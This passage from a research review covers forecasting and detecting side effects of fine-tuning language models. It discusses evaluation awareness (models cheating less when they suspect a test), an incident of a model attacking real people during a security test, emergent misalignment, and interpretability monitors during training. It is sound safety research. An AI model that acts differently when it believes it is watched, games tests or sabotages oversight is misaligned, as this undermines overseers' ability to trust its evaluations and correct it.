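In 2026, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* identified a bias in this kind of extrapolation, which typically predicts more failures than will occur. That is the safer error, but the extrapolation can predict too few failures if real use includes a rare situation in which the model fails very often and the test sample contains no example of it.

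That exception matters especially for value interventions, because a fix can create a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. Suppose the white-lie model now reveals secrets almost every time the person asking claims to be a worried relative, and that this happens in one conversation in 50,000. A sample of 1,000 conversations has a 98% chance of containing no such case. In that case, the riskiest conversations in the sample would have nothing to do with worried relatives, so extrapolating from them would not reveal the fault.

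The same work proposes adding a term to a model's training that makes its failures easier to forecast. This substantially reduced forecast error without harming performance on the main task in two small experiments, one with a language model playing a password game and one with an agent moving around a grid. But in a large chat model, developers would also have to check the extra training for side effects.

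### When the model recognises the test

All tests before release rely on the assumption that a model behaves in them roughly as it will in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested, weakens this assumption. In one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of episodes the model considered whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2, 2026).

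The 96% measures suspicion, not its effect on behaviour. If a model suspects a test but acts as usual, its suspicion doesn't affect the result. Models can also suspect a test in real use. One participant in a discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* on the forum LessWrong says this happens when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. The participant also says that suspicion is lower in replayed conversations than in real ones, unless the replay has to simulate tools.

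Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its decisions. Investigators examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far the suspicion shaped something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high enough to indicate a connection between the suspicion and a decision, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for the better.

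*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. It describes an experiment with a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and tested one line in one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

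Regression suites are a particular problem when one version of a model recognises tests more often than the other. The comparison might still be fair if both versions recognised the tests equally often and reacted in the same way. Suppose instead that both versions cheat 30% of the time in real use and 5% of the time when they recognise a test, but the old version recognises 20% of the tests and the new one 80%. The old version will cheat in 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25% of the tests and the new one in 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10%. The suite will show a 15-point improvement even though both versions cheat equally often in real use.

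A value intervention could itself teach a model to behave better when it recognises a test, if the training examples look like tests. The developers would see the target fault shrink and might see other behaviours improve too. Comparison with a control model trained on ordinary conversations wouldn't reveal the problem, because the control would not have learned to recognise tests in the same way.

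Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered its score.

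This seems to conflict with peralice's result, but the added line in that experiment also hinted at the test's purpose by saying that the benchmark measured behaviour. Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint rather than just to being tested. The models and tasks also differed. If a model's behaviour depends on its guess about a test's purpose, a regression suite can give false alarms as well as false reassurance. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

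Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5, during a security test at AISI, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replays, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

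A model that misbehaves in a test has shown that it can misbehave when it believes, or tells itself, that nobody will be hurt, and it may mistakenly believe the same in real use. Good behaviour in a test the model can recognise is much weaker evidence, but it is what a developer hopes to see before releasing a fix. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

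Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, and they can measure how much the tests still differ from real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track this difference directly. The comparison requires data from real use, so for a new model developers have to estimate the difference from internal use or from earlier versions, which may recognise tests less often than the new model does.

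Another approach is to suppress the model's sense of being tested and see what changes. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on an experiment that did this with activation steering. Weakening one internal representation that separates tests from ordinary conversations moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. The ordinary tests had therefore probably made the model look somewhat better than it was. The experiment can't show exactly by how much, because some of the extra misbehaviour may be a side effect of the steering itself.

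## Signs of off-target change inside the model

A behaviour test can miss a shift because no test case covers it or because the model detected the test. Researchers therefore also compare the internals of the old and new versions, a method called *model diffing*. They can do this on ordinary text, without prompting the model about the behaviour that may have changed.

### Subtracting one version from the other

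The basic procedure is to run the same texts through the model before and after training, record the activations at the same layer and position, subtract the old activations from the new ones, and average the differences over many texts. Suppose the activations average (2.0, 1.0) before training and (2.3, 0.6) afterwards, a difference of (0.3, −0.4). If the persona vector for honesty, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, −0.8), the projection of the difference onto it is 0.5, so the activations have moved half a unit in the direction of honesty.

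Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, interpret activation differences without specifying a trait in advance. For each of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, they averaged the differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then added this average to the model's activations as it wrote. With the average added, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a piece of light writing. An AI agent with access to such results identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

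Developers already know the purpose of their own fix, so this is mainly useful to outside auditors. The signal may also be unusually strong in these models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed it, so a fix that is a small part of a large training run may leave no detectable signal, even if it has side effects. *Diff Mining* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model's output probabilities, looking for words that have become more likely on unrelated text. This can reveal a change before it shows in the model's answers.

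In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of a known side effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 questions, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They then steered the original model with each feature to see which ones produced misaligned answers. The most effective feature represents a toxic character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour.

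This feature's activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. In some cases it also predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any appeared in the model's sampled answers. So internal signs can reveal problems that a behaviour test misses. But the researchers found the feature by studying models that were already plainly misaligned. To find a similar feature for confidentiality this way, a developer would first need a model that visibly leaks confidential information.

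### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder built for the original model to convert the activations from before and after training into features. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations never fell below 0.96, which alone would suggest that training changed very little, but the similarity between the lists of features fell as low as 0.56. For refusal training, the similarity at a late layer was 0.98 for the activations and 0.71 for the features.

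Cosine similarity and sparse autoencoder features are two measures of the same change. Cosine similarity stays high when two vectors have a large part in common. For example, (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.999, but removing the first number from each lowers the cosine to 0. A sparse autoencoder subtracts a constant from the activations before computing features, which can remove much of the common part. It also sets weak features to zero, so a small change can switch a feature on or off.

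The raw similarity probably understates the change, but the feature similarity may overstate it, because an autoencoder built for the original model may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately. Applying random changes of the same size would help show how much of the drop in similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

Many of the disrupted features had no obvious connection with the task. After training on logical inference, 40% of the features counted at the late layer were related to computer code, but that was only four features out of ten. Chopra's claim that safety training mostly affects early layers also rests on a small count. Refusal training disrupted 30 features at an early layer and 10 at a late one, the reverse of the usual pattern. But the method selects about ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the difference is between three directions at the early layer and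 one at the late layer. Feature similarity at the early layer was 0.90 after refusal training and 0.89 after mathematics training, which gives no sign that refusal training changed that layer more.

A list of changed features is more useful to a developer than a similarity score because it suggests what to test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7% to 27% of features shifted during fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. In the misaligned models, features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language became less active. A developer with this list could write test cases about users in distress, even if the training data never mentioned such users.

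### Monitoring a model during training

Developers can also make these comparisons at *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that works as follows:

1. Before training, they build vectors for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, openness to correction, sycophancy and confidence.
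2. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations at the end of each prompt, and project the average onto the seven vectors.
3. They subtract the projections from before training, which leaves seven numbers that describe how the model has drifted.
4. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turns these numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

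They fitted the random forests on 48 training runs and tested them on 36 runs that used three other datasets. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Of 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of the model's scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of these and raised five false alarms. Its AUROC was 0.989, so it almost always scored a dangerous checkpoint above a safe one.

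The result is less solid than 468 checkpoints would suggest, because each run supplied 13 of them and neighbouring checkpoints are very similar. The datasets also made the task easier. All 24 runs on two collections of bad advice produced dangerous models and none of the 12 runs on number sequences did, so a monitor could have done well just by detecting training on advice.

To rule this out, Nghiem and colleagues trained the models on either dangerous or sensible answers to questions about extreme sports. Sensible answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as dangerous ones did. Even so, the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. The choice of traits also mattered. In the main test, a monitor based on seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints.

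The monitor gives little advance warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that the model doesn't have to write any answers and no judge has to score them. Developers could run it at every checkpoint and save their full battery of tests for when it raises an alarm.

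The monitor also needs refitting when the training method or the model changes. A monitor fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints on full fine-tuning runs. One fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though refitting it on that model's runs cut the misses to 16%. The fitting data also has to include enough dangerous examples. When the researchers withheld both the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports data, the monitors missed 68%.

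For an ordinary fix, developers would therefore need earlier training runs with the kind of side effect they want to catch. They can't read the side effect directly from the seven numbers. Nghiem and colleagues caution that the traits work as a set and are not separate measures of behaviour, so a fall along the honesty vector doesn't show that the model lies more.

### When to stop training

Checkpoints also show when a side effect begins. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code and compared each with a control trained on secure code. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds, and three others did with one. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the models in these seven runs had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Stopping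 there would have kept at least 90% of the task in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

Misalignment came much earlier when the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice. All twelve models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and no run could reach 90% without misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this is because medical advice, unlike code, is close in meaning to the test questions about harm and safety. Honesty and confidentiality are also closely related, so early stopping may not help the developers of the white-lie model much.

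The 93% is probably somewhat optimistic. A checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the control was not statistically significant, so misalignment too weak to detect could have begun earlier. Developers also have to test for the right side effect to know when to stop. In the coding experiment, 13 runs became less truthful, compared with the seven that became misaligned on the general test. In two of the 13, truthfulness began to fall when the model had learned little or none of the task, so early stopping could not have helped.

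Lowering the learning rate can also reduce misalignment. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't give the researchers access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Comparing the finished versions

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that describes two versions of a model with one shared list of features. For each feature, it learns one vector for rebuilding the old version's activations and another for rebuilding the new version's. Dividing the length of the new vector by the sum of both lengths shows how the feature has changed. A result of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both versions. If the old vector has length 3 and the new one length 1, the result is 0.25, so training has weakened the feature.

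*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to look for side effects without access to the fine-tuning data. The method, MNEME, runs about 200 million tokens of general text or chat through the model before and after fine-tuning. A language model then describes the crosscoder's features and sorts them into subjects. After the researchers removed weapons-related knowledge from three models, MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying the exam subjects on which the models had got worse.

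It did less well on a model trained on insecure code, where it found 63% of the exam subjects in which performance had fallen. The researchers also found that training had strengthened 68% of the features that a language model had linked to harmful behaviour, though their introduction gives the figure as 50%. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many unrelated features also became stronger, because training may have strengthened most features, harmful or not.

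In a third test, on a model that had become less safe after training on ordinary instruction data, MNEME scored 92.9%, while GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing from the type of training alone. Comparing the model's internals added nothing here, because people already knew that this kind of training weakens refusals.

Ordinary crosscoders have trouble with narrow changes. They learn to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible, and a feature that appears everywhere improves the reconstruction far more than one that fine-tuning changed in a few situations. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that a crosscoder's setup can create apparent differences that do not come from the models.

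Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to correct the bias towards common features. They reserve 80% of the features for differences between the versions and add a penalty that falls only when those features reproduce the change in activations. If Δ is the change and *z* holds the reserved features, the penalty is

‖Δ − (W_new − W_old) z‖²

where W_new and W_old rebuild the two versions' activations. They also include answers that each version wrote to general prompts, since this is where the effects of training are likely to show.

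The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten fine-tuned models with known changes, such as false beliefs about baking or a tendency to give reckless advice. For each one, it steered the model with the three features that had changed most. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models, while the best older crosscoder did so in six. In the misaligned models, Delta-Crosscoder also found a feature that controls refusals. Strengthening this feature made the models refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones.

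The weakest result came from a model that had learned to like cats by training on number sequences. Steering with the feature had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the original model it increased talk of animals in general. A side effect on values could easily be this faint.

When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama, every reserved feature scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the method doesn't produce false differences. A harmless fine-tune would be a harder test because it would also change some features, and a developer would have to work out which of them matter.

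### Does internal change mean a change in behaviour?

A large internal change may have little effect on what a model does. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters to classify sentiment, answer questions or translate. They measured how much each layer changed, then estimated how much corrupting each connection inside the model would affect the output. The layers that changed most were generally not the ones that mattered most for the task. A developer who looked only for the biggest change could therefore end up examining parts of the model that hardly affect its answers.

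Training on one task tended to do more damage to another when the two relied on many of the same components. To check that the shared components were responsible, the researchers froze them and trained only the rest of the model, which restored part of the lost performance. If honesty and confidentiality also share components, measuring this overlap might show that a fix for one puts the other at risk. But nearly all the effects in this experiment were losses of ability, so overlap might not show whether a value would become stronger or weaker.

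Even a feature that tracks a behaviour may not cause it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that researchers can read from a model's activations and information that the model uses to produce its answers. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations become readable before they become causal, that is, before changing them affects the answer. An internal sign could therefore appear before the behaviour, or without it. Steering with the feature, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did, is better than reading it for testing whether it causes the behaviour.

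Conversely, a model's behaviour can change even when its internals look the same. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an invented grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The other rules had made up about half of those in the models' output, but the models soon stopped using them. Their internal representations of these rules stayed intact for far longer, and they could still interpret the rules when they met them in a text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they took a model that wrote English and French and fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, and its representation of French began to break down only after that.

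The difference in timing comes from two kinds of movement in the parameters. The training data pushes the model steadily away from the abandoned rules, which moves the parameters a distance proportional to ηt after *t* steps at learning rate η. Random differences between batches push in varying directions and partly cancel out, so they move the parameters a distance proportional to η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for the steady push and 1/η² for the random drift. This matches the experiments, where cutting the learning rate to a third made the models take about three times as many steps to drop the rules, but about nine times as many to lose the representations.

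A low learning rate thus gives developers more time to finish a fix before random drift damages anything else. This might partly explain why gentler training reduced misalignment in GPT-4o, although Schreiber and Goldstein measured only the model's behaviour. The evidence for the two timescales comes mostly from small models. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned existing coding models, they saw a similar separation only in limited cases.

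A value could similarly fade from a model's behaviour while the model still represents it. If the white-lie model still represents what a secret is, a probe for that concept would work as well as before, even though the model now reveals secrets to anyone who asks. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a related problem, in which later training changes how a model reads a question but preserves the knowledge needed to answer it.

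Such side effects may be easy to repair. Luo and colleagues' bilingual model recovered its French immediately if they reintroduced the language before the representation had broken down. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But the fault that a fix was meant to remove may survive in the same way. A model that has stopped telling white lies probably still has most of what it needs to tell them, and later training on something else could make it start again.

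## Why there is no general theory of fine-tuning generalization

Most methods for forecasting or detecting side effects depend on earlier training runs of a similar kind. Nghiem and colleagues had to refit their monitor for a larger model, and Chen and colleagues built their forecaster on results from weaker models. A general theory of fine-tuning generalization would remove that need. It would predict the direction in which each behaviour will change, including behaviours nobody has tested, from the base model, dataset and training recipe alone.

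Training a model and testing it also shows how fine-tuning changes its behaviour, so a theory is useful only if it takes less work than training or covers behaviours that no test covers. Domingues and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is a pattern of changes in distinct behaviours, so a theory also has to specify which behaviours will change and how. A theory that can explain a rise in honesty as easily as a fall can't be used to predict which will happen.

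### Influence functions

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, have the right form for such a theory. They estimate how a model's parameters, and hence its outputs, would change if one more example joined the training set. Let g_z be the direction in which a training step on example *z* pushes the parameters, and g_U the gradient of some untargeted behaviour U. The estimated change in U is then proportional to

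g_U · (H⁻¹ g_z)

where H is a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Without H, this is the formula for a single training step. Including H allows for the rest of the training data, which resists movement in directions where the loss curves sharply.

This can reverse a forecast. In the earlier example, the gradients were (3, 1) for honesty and (1, −2) for tact. Their inner product is +1, so a step of honesty training should raise tact. Suppose the loss curves six times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. Dividing the first entry of the honesty gradient by six gives (0.5, 1), and the inner product becomes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so tact should fall.

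H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper found that the influential examples were more abstractly related to the model's answer in larger models, and that an example's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

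Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that it performed poorly in most settings. They give three reasons: the approximation of H introduces errors, it is uncertain whether fine-tuning has converged, and a change in parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour. Better approximations could fix only the first. The last affects any theory that predicts behaviour by forecasting parameters.

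### The model as a cast of characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, reason about characters instead of parameters. They hold that during pretraining, when a language model first trains on general text, it learns to simulate the many people and fictional beings in that text. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

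This idea explains several results that otherwise look unrelated. Someone who slips security holes into a beginner's program is more likely than most people to wish others harm, and someone who uses outdated bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century. Someone who writes insecure code for a security class is only doing what the teacher asked, which explains why training on that code doesn't lead to broad misbehaviour. The idea also applies to training that never demonstrates the behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

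There is also evidence inside the models. The feature with which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues controlled misalignment in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. They also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model no text to copy, and this suggests the training drew on something the model already represented. One model trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* traces similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Steering well-behaved models with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

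The persona selection model makes predictions that a developer could test. For example, Marks and colleagues expect that training an assistant to say it doesn't know its confidential system prompt will make it more willing to lie in general, so they recommend training it to say that it can't reveal the prompt.

Some results fit less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most down-voted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most up-voted answers caused it to a lesser degree. People who write highly rated chemistry answers are presumably competent and helpful, so training on their answers ought to do no harm. One could explain the harm by saying that experts on internet forums are blunter than a trained assistant, but if the answers had improved the model's conduct, the experts' helpfulness would have explained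 that equally well. The forecast depends on which character the forecaster imagines, and a dataset is usually compatible with several.

A switch to one bad character also doesn't fully explain the evidence from inside models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that different bad datasets led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of steering with any single feature. A model they trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

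Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. In its summary of the work, *persona selection model*, Anthropic also notes that post-training became longer and more intensive in 2025, and asks whether models will behave less like characters as this continues.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to explain where a trained behaviour will appear. They propose that a default character influences the model under every system prompt. A behaviour trained under a prompt that brings out something close to the default should therefore spread to other prompts, while one trained under a more unusual prompt should stay confined to it. They trained two models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under fifteen system prompts, for a total of 120 trained models. The further a prompt had moved the activations from their default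 before training, the more the behaviour stayed with that prompt afterwards. The correlation averaged 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. This helps to forecast how far a known behaviour will spread, but not which new behaviours will come with it.

### Nearness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of evil characters obscures an ordinary process, in which training affects a model's answers most on prompts that the model represents as similar to the training prompts. They averaged an unmodified model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After training on insecure code or bad advice, models tended to give more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of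 model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training.

The reported correlation uses the best layer for each model and scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts. It would probably be weaker for single prompts at a layer chosen in advance.

If nearness to the test questions matters, the form of the training data should matter as well as its moral content. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this by rewriting datasets of advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions, presumably because the test questions look more like requests for advice. Considering only what sort of character gives bad medical advice would give little reason to expect this difference.

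Li, Dai and colleagues also compared the trained models with unmodified models that they instructed to be evil. With the instruction, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, which they take as evidence that training doesn't simply install an evil character. But the results differed widely between the four models. In Gemma, the correlation was +0.69 with the instruction and −0.84 after training. In Olmo, it was nearly the same with the instruction (−0.66) as after training (−0.65).

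An instruction also precedes every prompt, whereas a character learned from bad advice might appear mainly when somebody asks for advice. The experiment is evidence against a complete change of character, but it is compatible with a character that some prompts bring out more than others.

Distance predicts harmfulness poorly when prompts differ only in wording. When Li, Dai and colleagues paraphrased the test questions, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction fitted to the trained model's own scores correlated better, at 0.33 to 0.42, but those scores are available only after training. The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning.

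The larger gap is that a prompt's distance from the training data indicates how much a model's answer will change but not in what way. After a model is trained on outdated bird names, its answers to the nearest prompts should change most, but distance alone doesn't show whether those answers will become cruel, kind or old-fashioned.

### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

A model trained on insecure code could learn only to write insecure code. According to Soligo and colleagues, as described by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, it often learns something broader because the general solution is easier to reach.

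Many different settings of a model's parameters fit the same training data. Training tends to favour settings that need only a small change to fit the data and that still fit it when the parameters shift slightly. If a model already has a representation that makes all kinds of harmful answers more likely, strengthening it may take a smaller change than building a new rule that applies only to finance. Soligo and colleagues compared broad and narrow misalignment on these kinds of measures of efficiency and stability, and found broad misalignment much easier to achieve.

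Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run behaved clearly better in general while fitting the training data equally well. The explanation is also consistent with Wang, Hu and colleagues' finding that harmful compliance spreads when no narrow rule fits the examples. If the explanation is right, a developer can keep a fix from spreading by making a narrow rule easy to learn, for instance by adding examples where the old behaviour is still right.

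Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the spread of unsafe advice by training only the last three layers, so how easy the narrow solution is may also depend on which parameters can change. An explanation based on ease therefore has to take the training recipe into account.

The account also needs a list of candidate solutions. For insecure code, "do harm" is an obvious candidate in hindsight. Honesty training could teach a model to avoid falsehoods, to volunteer everything it knows or to disregard people's feelings. A developer would have to think of all three and measure which is easiest for the model before using the account to predict whether the model would still keep confidences. If nobody thought of the easiest solution, the prediction will miss it.

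### Steering vectors and overlapping features

Other accounts propose a geometric cause in the model's activations. The most developed concerns subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. They found that the instruction works much like a steering vector, because it shifts the activations in a fairly constant direction. The shift slightly changes which numbers the model writes. Learning to imitate those numbers then shifts the copy's activations in nearly the same direction, and the copy comes to prefer the animal too.

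When Blank and colleagues undid the copy's shift along this one direction, over half of the acquired preference disappeared. They could also predict which preferences training on the numbers would pass on. For each of sixteen animals, they added that animal's steering vector to the unmodified model and measured how often it then named the animal. In a Qwen model, that frequency had a correlation of 0.75 with the preference after training. Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and training on the numbers didn't pass on those preferences either.

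Unlike distance, this method forecasts a particular behaviour and its direction before training, but it worked only in narrow conditions. The preference transferred with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. Transfer also required an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, as most developers' optimizers do. Steering vectors from one model were a poor guide to text written by another. The peacock preference, which the steering test had predicted, appeared only when training ran for ten passes through the data instead of two.

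Small errors can also build up over a long training run. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) describes the copy's training as recovering a hidden vector from noisy evidence. An error that is barely detectable in a single step can dominate the final result, so a forecast based on the first step may be unreliable.

A second geometric account relies on *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report that Minegishi and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in these terms. On this account, the training data lies close to a harmful direction, so learning from it pushes the model's answers towards harm.

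Li, Dai and colleagues found that different kinds of bad data can push a model in different harmful directions, which makes forecasting much harder. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. A repair that treated the insecure-code direction as universal would therefore have made this model worse.

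### Accidental cues in the training data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes side effects to how developers assemble their training data. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a dataset also share incidental features, such as a phrase or formatting style, and the model can learn to treat these as cues for the behaviour.

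Murray and colleagues traced several such cues in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in one collection of coding problems. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unwanted code. Another collection includes about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that reject the premise. The model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. These false denials became rarer when the researchers trained new versions with fewer of these questions, or with added questions about real inventions.

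This is better causal evidence than most of the other accounts have, and it suggests a remedy. Murray and colleagues also offer a different explanation for an error that Marks and colleagues discuss. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 may reply that this is incorrect and that the right answer is 13. Murray and colleagues treat such replies as a learned rebuttal triggered by the wrong cue. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is struggling to portray an assistant who is knowledgeable but also says no to apparent trick questions. Anthropic could test Murray and colleagues' explanation by removing the suspected examples and retraining, but it is less clear what result would count against Marks and colleagues' explanation.

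Cues explain why a trained behaviour turns up in the wrong place. They can't easily explain emergent misalignment, where a model trained on insecure code expresses a wish to enslave humans that appears nowhere in that code. They are also hard to use for forecasting because a dataset contains countless incidental features. Murray and colleagues' tool traces a failure back to the data only after someone has observed it.

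### What the accounts forecast for a warmer model

The accounts give quite different forecasts for Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training. The forecasts in this table follow from each account's rule, but its supporters did not publish them.

| Account | Forecast for factual errors | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | A rise or fall for each question | Calculate it from gradients |
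| Characters | More errors if the answers suggest a flatterer, fewer if they suggest a devoted nurse | Judge who would write the answers |
| Nearness | The largest change on prompts like the training conversations, in an unknown direction | Measure distances in the original model |
| Easier general solution | Warmth in all subjects unless a narrow rule fits; effect on errors unknown | Compare the ease of each solution |
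| Steering vectors | The same change as from adding a warmth vector | Steer the original model and test it |
| Accidental cues | Changes wherever a prompt contains the learned cues | Search the data for cues |

The warm models made more errors, especially when the user sounded sad. That fits the flatterer, who puts comfort before truth. But a forecaster who had imagined the nurse would have been wrong, and the persona selection model doesn't determine which of the two the training answers suggest. Marks and colleagues warn that training an assistant to appear emotionless could teach the model that the Assistant is hiding something. By the same reasoning, forced warmth might suggest insincerity, and so dishonesty. That argument would favour the flatterer, though it is easier to think of after seeing the result.

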